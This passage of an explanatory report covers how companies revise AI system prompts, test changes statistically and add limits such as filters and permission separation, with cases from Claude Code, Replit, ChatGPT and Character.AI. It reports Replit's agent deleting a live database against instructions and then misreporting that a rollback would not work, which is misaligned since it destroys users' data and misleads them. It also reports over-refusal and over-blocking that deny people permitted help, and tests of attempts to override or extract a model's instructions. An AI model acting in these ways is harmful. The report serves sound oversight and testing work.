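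All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied by model. More explicit rules also made models refuse more, but didn't reliably improve their judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open models.

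The test questions stay in use after the repair. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change.

### Writing and comparing versions

The new prompt should differ from the old one as little as possible, so that staff can tell what caused any change in the scores. Even moving a line counts as a change. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a survey of research on system-level instructions, cites evidence that the order of these instructions can make a model's answers less stable.

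This was the shop's prompt before the failure:

> You are the assistant for our homeware shop. Keep replies short and upbeat. Say yes whenever you can. Recommend our own products.

The proposed prompt drops one sentence and adds two rules:

> You are the assistant for our homeware shop. Keep replies short and upbeat. Recommend our own products. Before you suggest a cleaning product, consider what the customer has already used. Never suggest adding one product to another unless both labels allow it. If a mixture could be dangerous, say so first, even if that makes the reply longer. If someone has already mixed products, tell them to leave the room, get fresh air and call the emergency number if they feel unwell.

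The exception for longer replies keeps warnings from conflicting with the instruction to be short. The last rule is for people who would get no help if the prompt simply banned the subject.

Staff run each version of the prompt 25 times on 40 dangerous questions, 40 harmless ones and 8 from people who have already mixed something. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Dangerous advice, out of 1,000 answers | Harmless questions answered well, out of 1,000 | Correct first aid, out of 200 |
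|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 31 | 982 | 171 |
| Old prompt with the emergency line | 2 | 604 | 38 |
| New prompt | 1 | 969 | 197 |
| New prompt with "Say yes whenever you can" put back | 9 | 972 | 195 |
| New prompt without the rule on mixing | 14 | 980 | 196 |
| New prompt without the first-aid rule | 1 | 970 | 158 |

The emergency line worked, but it also stopped the chatbot from answering about four in ten harmless questions and kept first-aid advice from most people who needed it. The ablations in the last three rows suggest that deleting "Say yes whenever you can" and adding the rule on mixing both reduced the dangerous advice, and that the first-aid rule is worth keeping.

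For an ablation, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises removing one part while holding everything else fixed, and points out that deleting text also shortens the prompt, which may itself affect the answers. The *AskALCF* developers had a similar difficulty isolating the effect of an edit. Their assistant asked too many follow-up questions, so they rewrote the instruction responsible and replayed users' questions with the old prompt, the new prompt and the old prompt again. The repeat showed how much answers varied when the prompt stayed the same. The new wording also made the assistant skip follow-up questions it needed to ask, and changed answers in a control set that should have stayed the same. The developers concluded that they would need a placebo, an edit with no relevant content, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of editing the prompt at all.

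Removing one line at a time can also hide the effect of redundant lines. If either of two warnings is enough to stop the bad advice, deleting just one changes nothing, so an editor who tests each separately may wrongly conclude that both are useless.

The shop should test a new line inside the whole prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), an instruction produced the right answer to a short reasoning puzzle every time when used on its own, but in only 0% to 30% of runs within a long production prompt. The shop should also repeat the comparison on every model the chatbot might use, including any cheaper backup. If the model is also due for an upgrade, *AI Assurance* recommends testing the new model with the old prompt before changing the prompt.

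The six versions in the table produce 13,200 answers, too many for staff to read, so a grading model has to score most of them. Such graders can be far too generous. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a study in which models received ten instructions at once. A grading model scored 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but a program that checked each instruction found that 21.3% did. Staff should therefore check the grader's scores by hand, as they did when they reproduced the failure.

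Developers should also check which questions led to the dangerous answers. If all 31 came from two questions, the new prompt may have fixed only the answers to those two.

### Approving and releasing the change

Someone other than the writer should approve the new prompt. That person needs to see the complete text that reaches the model, since other code may add instructions, as happened with Grok in July 2025. They should also read the failed answers, because they can't tell from a score of 969 out of 1,000 whether the other 31 were awkwardly worded or cruel.

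Commey suggests releasing a change to 5% to 10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old version if results get worse. This works well for obvious faults on a busy service. The shop gets about 2,000 questions a week about stubborn stains, so 5% of two days' traffic is about 29 questions. If one answer in 100 were dangerous, staff would have only a 25% chance of seeing one. A small company so has to rely more on tests before release and keep watching for longer afterwards. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial system that checks later records for the same type of failure and can reopen the investigation if the failure recurs.

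Each version of the prompt should have a number, a date, an author, a reason for the change and its test scores, and every conversation log should record which version was running. Staff can then restore an old prompt in minutes and match a complaint to the version in use at the time.

### The Claude Code review

Even a careful company can miss the effect of one line of a prompt, as the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 shows. The table lists the three changes behind the decline, with the dates Anthropic reports and the reason for each change.

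| In effect | Change | Reason | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Long waits made the screen appear frozen | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after more than an hour | Faster and cheaper return to old sessions | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
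| 16 to 20 April | Length limits added to the system prompt | The new Opus 4.7 model wrote too much | The quality of its programming work fell |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as a record of why the model made each edit. The bug in the second change kept erasing this record, so the model had less and less information about its own decisions. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up some customers' usage allowances faster, because the software had to process more text from scratch.

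Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but found them hard to separate from normal variation in feedback. Users of AI products often say that a model has got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that in late 2023 people accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", which OpenAI denied. The Claude Code complaints were also inconsistent, because between 26 March and 7 April a user could have the lower effort setting, the bug, both or neither, depending on their settings and whether they had taken a long break. Less than a week after the bug was gone, Anthropic introduced the length limits, which caused different symptoms.

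Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because many of them used different versions from the public. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to see, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. The bug had already passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic calls the affected sessions a "corner case", but they were ordinary for some customers. Simon Willison, for example, had 11 such sessions open when he read Anthropic's review, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

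The line in the system prompt was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4.7, which made it harder for users to tell whether a problem came from the prompt or the new model. The limits also applied to two older models that had not prompted the complaint about length.

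While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on 20 April, four days after release.

Anthropic has not published the size of that evaluation, the starting score, or whether 3% means percentage points. Chance could explain a small drop in one evaluation out of many, since about one in 20 tests of a harmless change will look significant at the usual 5% level. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, although both presumably attempted the same tasks. Removing the line had little downside, so Anthropic was right not to wait for stronger evidence.

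Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools for reviewing prompt changes and will apply changes meant for one model only to that model. Changes that could make the product less capable will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use the public version. The company also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

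These controls match the faults quite well, but they came after weeks of customer complaints. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, some users told Fortune that the company's first response left them feeling "gaslit". Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. The company could have looked for a similar shift in its own staff's sessions without waiting for evaluation scores to fall.

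### Why small test sets miss a 3% drop

Suppose that the old prompt completes 80% of tasks and the new one 77%. If each version gets its own random selection of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is about

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.77, the formula becomes 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks for each version. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

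Running both versions on the same tasks lowers this number. When each version gets different tasks, one may score lower because it got more of the hard ones. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* that comparing results task by task removes this source of variation. Only tasks that one version completes and the other fails affect the comparison.

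Suppose the new prompt fails where the old one succeeded on 6% of all tasks, and succeeds where the old one failed on 3%. The net drop is still three percentage points, but about 780 tasks are now enough to detect it. The table shows the chance of detecting the drop.

| Tasks per version | Different tasks for each version | Same tasks for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 30% |
| 500 | 21% | 61% |
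| 1,000 | 37% | 89% |
| 2,900 | 80% | Over 99% |

The saving depends on how consistent the model is. If its result on each task is nearly random, the two versions will differ on many tasks by chance. Averaging several runs of each task reduces that noise.

Commey recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases that a team can run on every change, and describes it as large enough to detect regressions with statistical confidence. A set that size can detect a fall from 26 correct answers to 9, but even 200 cases would usually miss a three-point drop. A team can run a small set after each edit and a much larger one before release.

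### How many instructions a prompt can hold

*PFAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for electricity-grid analysis that turns confirmed failures and user-flagged errors into new prompt rules for all later sessions. After a few incidents, a prompt may contain dozens of added rules. Each rule may be sensible, but models follow long lists less reliably than short ones.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence and lists of words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of them in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80 rules. Writing the rules as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference.

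A score that counts only responses following every rule falls as rules are added, even if the model follows each rule just as reliably. If a model follows each rule independently with probability q, it follows all N of them with probability q^N. For Sonnet 5, the results imply a q of about 99.4% with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40, so the model also became less reliable on individual rules.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) measured the share of instructions that models followed as the total rose from one to 20. That share fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. These figures exaggerate the problem for a well-edited prompt, because the study chose instructions at random from a pool of 22 and some were incompatible, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. An instruction to produce JSON, a strict data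 format, ruled out nine others. Rewriting the prompt to group the rules and settle conflicts raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points but did not help Sonnet.

Extra instructions can also make a model worse at its main task. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), adding a formatting rule lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 6% to 10%. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) reports a much larger effect on questions about images, where a system message reduced Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 83.1 to 52.4. The drop in Claude Code's quality seems less surprising given these results.

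Users may also ask for something the prompt forbids. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on such conflicts, running each test five times. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases; GPT-5.4 did so in 98.3%. Models kept to limits on topic and tone in 93.8% of cases and obeyed a ban on one named tool in 89.5%, but they obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%.

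Adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of requests. The score fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, but an answer then had to both obey the rule and use the prescribed words to pass. McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that prompts are weak.

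Long conversations can also reduce compliance. Kutomanov's review includes a 2026 study in which compliance with even a single instruction fell by more than 11% over 50 turns. In an earlier study, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points. The shop could put its rule on mixing products at the end of the prompt and test whether that helps, but deleting rules it no longer needs is probably the better habit.

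### Prompts that a program rewrites

A program can also read recorded failures and propose better prompts. The best-known method is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. At the shop it would work like this:

1. The chatbot answers a few test questions with the current prompt.
2. A second model reads the conversations, the scores and written feedback, such as "recommended adding acid to bleach", and rewrites the prompt.
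3. The chatbot tries the new prompt on the same questions. If the score improves, the program runs it on a larger validation set.
4. The program keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation question, even if its average is lower, and chooses from these when it starts the next rewrite.
5. When the budget runs out, the prompt with the best average wins.

Keeping several good prompts stops the search from settling too early on one approach. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average and needed up to 35 times fewer runs.

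Later tests had mixed results. Giummarra and colleagues tried GEPA on two newer open models. It raised success on mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8% for one and from 82.8% to 90.4% for the other, but did not help either model answer questions that required facts from several documents. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six methods, including GEPA, on 559 chess puzzles. Some models improved, but none of the methods raised GPT-5.6's average. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants of GEPA that gained up to 11.22 percentage points over the starting prompt with 20 full validation runs, compared with GEPA's 30.

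Some apparent gains are luck. If a program tests k prompts on the same n questions and keeps the best, the winner will look better than the original even when none of them is. Giummarra and colleagues estimate this false gain as roughly

**(σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k)**

where σ measures how much the difference between two prompts varies from question to question. In one of their experiments, nine prompts and 100 questions gave a false gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points, and on new questions it scored 0.8 points below the original, a difference too small to be significant. The same thing can happen to a person who tries nine wordings by hand, which is why the shop locked away 20 questions.

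An optimiser may also make a prompt worse at meeting requirements that the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers, including GEPA, on prompts that asked for a correct answer in a fixed format with citations. The optimisers received only the score for correctness. On one task, correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but citation violations also rose, by 10.7 to 41.6 points.

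The citation problem arose because the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, and a limit on output length often cut it off before it reached the answer. Raising the limit fixed the problem. The key phrase of each rule was still in the prompt in 61 of 63 cases, so someone who read the new prompt would have found little wrong with it. At the shop, a similar limit could cut off a safety warning. An optimiser there should get scores for harmless questions and first aid as well as for dangerous advice, and a person should still approve the result.

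### Whether to publish the prompt

Publishing a system prompt lets customers see when a product has changed. InfoQ quotes a commenter who felt it was deceptive for Anthropic to change Claude Code's prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one, and who wanted at least a notice. Businesses that build on a product also need notice of changes so they know when to repeat their own tests.

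Publishing a prompt also lets outsiders check a fix. After Grok's failure in July 2025, journalists could see that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims under some conditions. A Reddit user claimed that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced their removal. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, partly because the user's workaround seemed to improve the results, but one person's experience is weak evidence. A dated public copy of the prompt would help settle the matter.

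The best argument for keeping a prompt secret is that it can reveal flaws the company has not yet fixed. If the company adds an emergency line to block a particular request, attackers who read it can learn what to ask for and which words to avoid. A deployer's prompt may also contain business information. A published prompt can falsely reassure readers if other code adds text to it, so a company that publishes its prompt should include the added text or say that it exists.

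Keeping the prompt secret offers less protection than companies may hope. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models instructed to withhold information did so in 82% of cases on average when users tried to get it. A prompt is therefore a poor place for passwords or other information that would cause harm if leaked.

On balance, developers of widely used products should publish their standing prompts with a dated list of changes. They can withhold a line added in an emergency for a short, fixed period and say that they are doing so. The shop has even less reason to withhold its prompt, because customers ought to read its rule about mixing products anyway.

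### When a prompt is the wrong remedy

A prompt works poorly against habits that training has made strong. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined how GPT-4o followed its instructions as an assistant for personal reflection. Rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit on reply length, changed its behavior. But when the prompt told it to challenge users gently, it did so in only 1.2% of its replies. After the wording against excessive validation was strengthened, validating replies fell from 84% to 52%, although the participants had also changed. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such rules better. Still, if several firm rewordings barely change the score, the developer should look at the training data and reward signals. Meanwhile, a prompt can serve as a temporary fix, as OpenAI's line about goblins did.

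The developer also needs a different remedy if the model cannot distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that a stricter prompt will then mostly make it refuse more of both. For instance, the shop's chatbot may lack the information that a particular toilet cleaner contains acid. Giving it the product's safety sheet would help more than another instruction to be careful.

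Some harms are too serious to rely on an instruction to prevent them. GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt in 98.3% of McCauley and colleagues' tests, but that still leaves about 17 failures in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. If an agent could delete a customer's records, the company should remove its permission to delete them rather than rely on an instruction not to.

In testing, the shop's new prompt produced one dangerous answer in 1,000. Customers' questions are mostly safer than the test questions, so the actual rate should be lower. But at 2,000 questions a week, a customer could still get dangerous advice within months. Staff can release the new prompt and remove the emergency line once they have a separate filter that checks each reply for advice to mix bleach with an acid.

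## Changing what the system may do

The filter the shop still needs is a system limit, which restricts what the product can do but leaves the model and its instructions unchanged. Companies can also shorten conversations, take tools away from an agent, keep children out or withdraw a feature. Each of these limits takes something away from people who were using the product safely, so the choice depends on how bad the failure is and what causes it.

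### The range of limits

The table runs only roughly from mild to severe, because a very sensitive filter can restrict users more than a narrow age rule.

| Limit | Failure it suits | What users lose | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Harmful content that a program can recognise in a message or reply | Some harmless answers | Block replies that combine bleach with an acid |
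| Routing to a safer model | A subject that one model handles better than another | Speed or a familiar tone | Send questions about chemicals to a more careful model |
| Shorter sessions | Behaviour that gets worse as a conversation grows | Long projects | Start a new chat after 30 messages |
| Fewer tool permissions, or human approval | Harmful actions, especially irreversible ones | Convenience | Staff approve any order of more than ten bottles |
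| Age or account rules | Harm concentrated in one group, or repeated misuse by a few people | Access, including for people placed in the group by mistake | No advice on drain cleaner for children's accounts |
| Withdrawal of a feature | Harm that the feature can cause even when it works as designed | Everything the feature did | The chatbot stops giving cleaning advice |

A limit helps only if it addresses the cause. When the shop's agent ordered 40 bottles of limescale remover, a cap on order size would have stopped the order, but a filter on messages would have missed it because the agent's message to the customer was harmless.

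A session limit suits a model that becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that breaks its safety rules. A session limit can't prevent a dangerous first reply, however.

In February 2023, long conversations with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot produced hostile and bizarre replies. Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, then raised the limits to six and 60 within days. A cap is quick to introduce, but it also ends harmless long conversations. ChatGPT's reminders to take a break are less restrictive, since users can ignore them.

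Routing usually disrupts the user less than a refusal because the conversation continues. However, the replacement model may write in a different tone, and one companion user interviewed by Eom and colleagues felt punished by a sudden change of tone.

### Replit and limits outside the model

The model receives instructions as text, along with the user's messages and anything the tools return, and it may follow some other part of that text instead. A permission check is ordinary code that runs after the model produces a command. If the agent's login doesn't allow it to delete records, the database rejects a delete command regardless of what the conversation contained.

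Replit, whose AI agent builds software for people who may not be programmers, changed what the agent may do after a failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent in a 12-day experiment when it deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the agent did so despite clear instructions and without asking for confirmation.

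Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. SaaStr pointed out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false answer. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Like Grok's account of its own instructions, that reply is poor evidence of the cause.

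Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. In the post, which NDTV reproduced, he said the company was separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". The agent now works on a development copy, and a person has to move any changes into the live version. Replit also improved its rollback system and added a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent being able to make them.

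A firmer instruction would have taken less work, but the agent had already disobeyed a clear one. The separation reduces what the agent can destroy when it makes a mistake. Replit did not publish a measured effect with the announcement, but this limit is easier to check than most because a tester can tell the agent to delete live data and check whether the deletion is blocked.

The protection is limited. Digital Watch describes the separation as standard for new apps, so owners of older apps may need to check whether they have it. Replit also plans to let the agent help move data into production, which would bring back some of the risk unless a person approves each move. Replit's change also doesn't protect other companies' customers. A year later, developers who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported losing files and entire databases.

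Requiring human approval is a weaker safeguard than removing the permission, because the person may approve without reading. Someone who gets 50 requests a day will soon click "yes" from habit. The shop therefore asks staff to approve only unusually large orders and lets the agent place small ones without approval, because customers can return them.

Filters also sit outside the model, so they may still block an unsafe output that a user has persuaded the chatbot to produce. But most filters are models themselves, and they sometimes block safe content or let unsafe content through. Age rules can fail in a similar way, because the code may enforce the rule correctly but rely on a wrong estimate of the user's age.

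### Where to set a filter

A typical filter scores each message on how likely it is to be harmful and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a product has a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and its staff are choosing between two thresholds.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful conversations caught | 95% | 80% |
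| Share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful conversations stopped | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked conversations that are harmful | 9% | 44% |

The strict setting correctly allows 99% of harmless conversations, yet more than 90% of the conversations it blocks are harmless, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

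The two settings are about equally good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. On the d′ measure that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for prompts, the strict setting scores 3.97 and the lenient one 3.93, so they could be the same filter with two thresholds. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs a better filter or more information, such as the earlier messages in the conversation.

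Changing from the lenient to the strict setting stops 150 more harmful conversations and blocks 8,991 more harmless ones:

**8,991 ÷ 150 ≈ 60**

The strict setting is therefore worth using if missing one harmful conversation is worse than blocking 60 harmless ones. That is clearly true for instructions on suicide but not for crude jokes, where a company using the strict setting would annoy thousands of people to prevent very little harm.

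How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing 60 people a hotline number they don't need is justified if it reaches one who does, but closing 60 innocent accounts to stop one harmful user would be indefensible. The same filter can therefore use a low threshold for adding a hotline number, a higher one for switching models and a still higher one for blocking the reply. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context before the company bans an account, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance.

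A second check can improve the trade-off. Suppose a slower model reads only the 10,940 conversations that the strict setting flagged, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The product then stops about 903 harmful conversations and blocks 999 harmless ones. The lenient setting blocks the same number of harmless conversations but stops 103 fewer harmful ones. The second model needs to use different evidence, because a copy of the first filter would mostly repeat its mistakes. People could do this check instead, but at two minutes per conversation, the reviews would take about 365 hours in total, and users would wait too long for an answer.

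In August 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. It did not publish the old or new settings, or say how many more harmless conversations the change would block, so outsiders couldn't judge the trade-off.

The shop's decision is easier. Suppose that with its new prompt, the chatbot still gives one dangerous answer per 20,000 questions about stains, or about one every ten weeks. A filter that catches 95% of these would let one through about every four years, provided the wordings that cause the chatbot's errors don't also tend to cause the filter's. The filter would also wrongly flag about 20 replies a week. Staff can answer those customers themselves, so the shop chooses the strict setting.

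A small company can base such a filter on existing policies. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released safety policies for protecting teenagers that developers can adapt into filters for their own products. OpenAI advised combining the policies with other safeguards, including product design, user controls and monitoring.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI published its August 2025 account after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). For the update, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. OpenAI also switched sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer models, made crisis hotlines easier to reach and added reminders to take breaks.

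The table shows results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A poor response here is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for these conversations.

| Subject | Users with possible signs in a given week | Fall in poor responses in real use | Good responses in a difficult automated test | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
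|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | From 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | From 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | From 50% to 97% | 42% |

These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT improved, but they don't show how often it still fails. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate in real use, so a 65% fall could mean that poor responses dropped from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Of every million people who use ChatGPT in a week, about 1,500 have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such exchange, about 105 of them would get a poor response at a failure rate of 7%, and about ten would at 0.7%.

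The clinicians' results show a smaller improvement than the company's automated ones. In August, OpenAI had said GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further fall of 65% would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 directly with GPT-4o found a reduction of 39% for psychosis and mania. The clinicians rated especially difficult conversations, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. They also disagreed with one another in about a quarter of cases.

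Because OpenAI introduced several changes together, it's impossible to tell from its figures how much the routing or the reminders contributed. To learn whether a limit works, a company should introduce it separately, or compare users who have it with users who don't, if it can do so without leaving anyone in danger.

Some risks become clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. In difficult tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the changes increased safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting scores, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%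 safe responses or from 60% to 90%.

### Two approaches to teenagers

On Character.AI, people chat with characters that other users have created. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits and questions from regulators, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced a new age-checking system. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

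A filter might have caught some of the failures that preceded the announcement. Nolan describes a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. But the company gave a broader reason for withdrawing the feature. In a statement quoted by K-12 Dive, it referred to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the harm comes from spending hours a day with a character, every reply may comply with the rules and leave a filter nothing to block, so withdrawing the feature is the right kind of limit.

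There is little evidence of what the limit achieved. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the platform's age enforcement as weak and says it is easy to sign up with a false age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The states wanted any sale of the company to address child safety and age checks. Their notice contains allegations and doesn't establish how many children still use the chat.

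The company had filed for bankruptcy two days before that notice, but this doesn't show that the limit caused the bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs, but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

OpenAI prefers to let teenagers use its AI but restrict what they can get from it. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* compares keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until it turned 18. The comparison fits homework better than companionship, so it suits ChatGPT better than Character.AI. Teenagers who can't get weapons information from ChatGPT can still use it to study, but taking away their open-ended chat on Character.AI removes most of what the app was for.

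OpenAI announced its limits on weapons information on 30 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report, places them in a period of growing scrutiny of chatbots' risks to young people and of companies' role in detecting threats. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, describes the main changes:

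- Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems that someone could misuse, even if they show no violent intent.
- Users of any age will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. ChatGPT won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons.
- ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account.

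With the first rule, OpenAI accepts blocking some harmless requests to make it harder for a teenager to plan an attack. For example, a 16-year-old who wants to know how a burglar alarm works for a physics project may get a vague answer. This tradeoff is reasonable for detailed weapons instructions, which few teenagers need, but more doubtful for security systems, which many people ask about for ordinary reasons.

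The rule depends on OpenAI's age prediction, which uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether someone is under 18. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, a verification company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no figures on how often the system makes this mistake. Even a fairly accurate system could misclassify many people. If 100 of every 1,000 users were teenagers, and the system recognised 90% of them but also flagged 5% of adults, it would place 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the restricted version and leave ten teenagers in the adult one.

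OpenAI has not yet published any measurements of the new limits' effect. It said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, before the limits began. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, with updates every six months. The first report will cover July to December 2026, but the new limits were due to start only in the weeks after 30 October, so it can show little about whether they work. Rijo adds that OpenAI hasn't committed to reporting particular figures, such as the number of chats that ChatGPT ends or the error rate of its age prediction.

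### Over-blocking as a failure

A refusal can be dangerous. For example, the shop's emergency line put people at risk if they had already mixed chemicals and needed first-aid advice. Staff should rank reports of over-blocking by severity, as they do other reports, and place blocked emergency answers near the top.

These failures are hard to count from complaints, since most people who get a pointless refusal rephrase the question or leave. A company can learn more by reading a random sample of blocked conversations. If 270 out of 300 are harmless, the filter blocks nine harmless conversations for every harmful one. Users care about a different number, the share of all harmless conversations that the filter blocks. To estimate it, staff multiply the total number of blocked conversations by 90% and divide by the total number of harmless conversations.

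A filter's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. A self-harm filter might wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations overall but a far higher share of those from nurses or bereaved parents, who have good reasons to discuss suicide. Staff should therefore sort the sample by subject and by the user's reason for asking, when the user has volunteered one.

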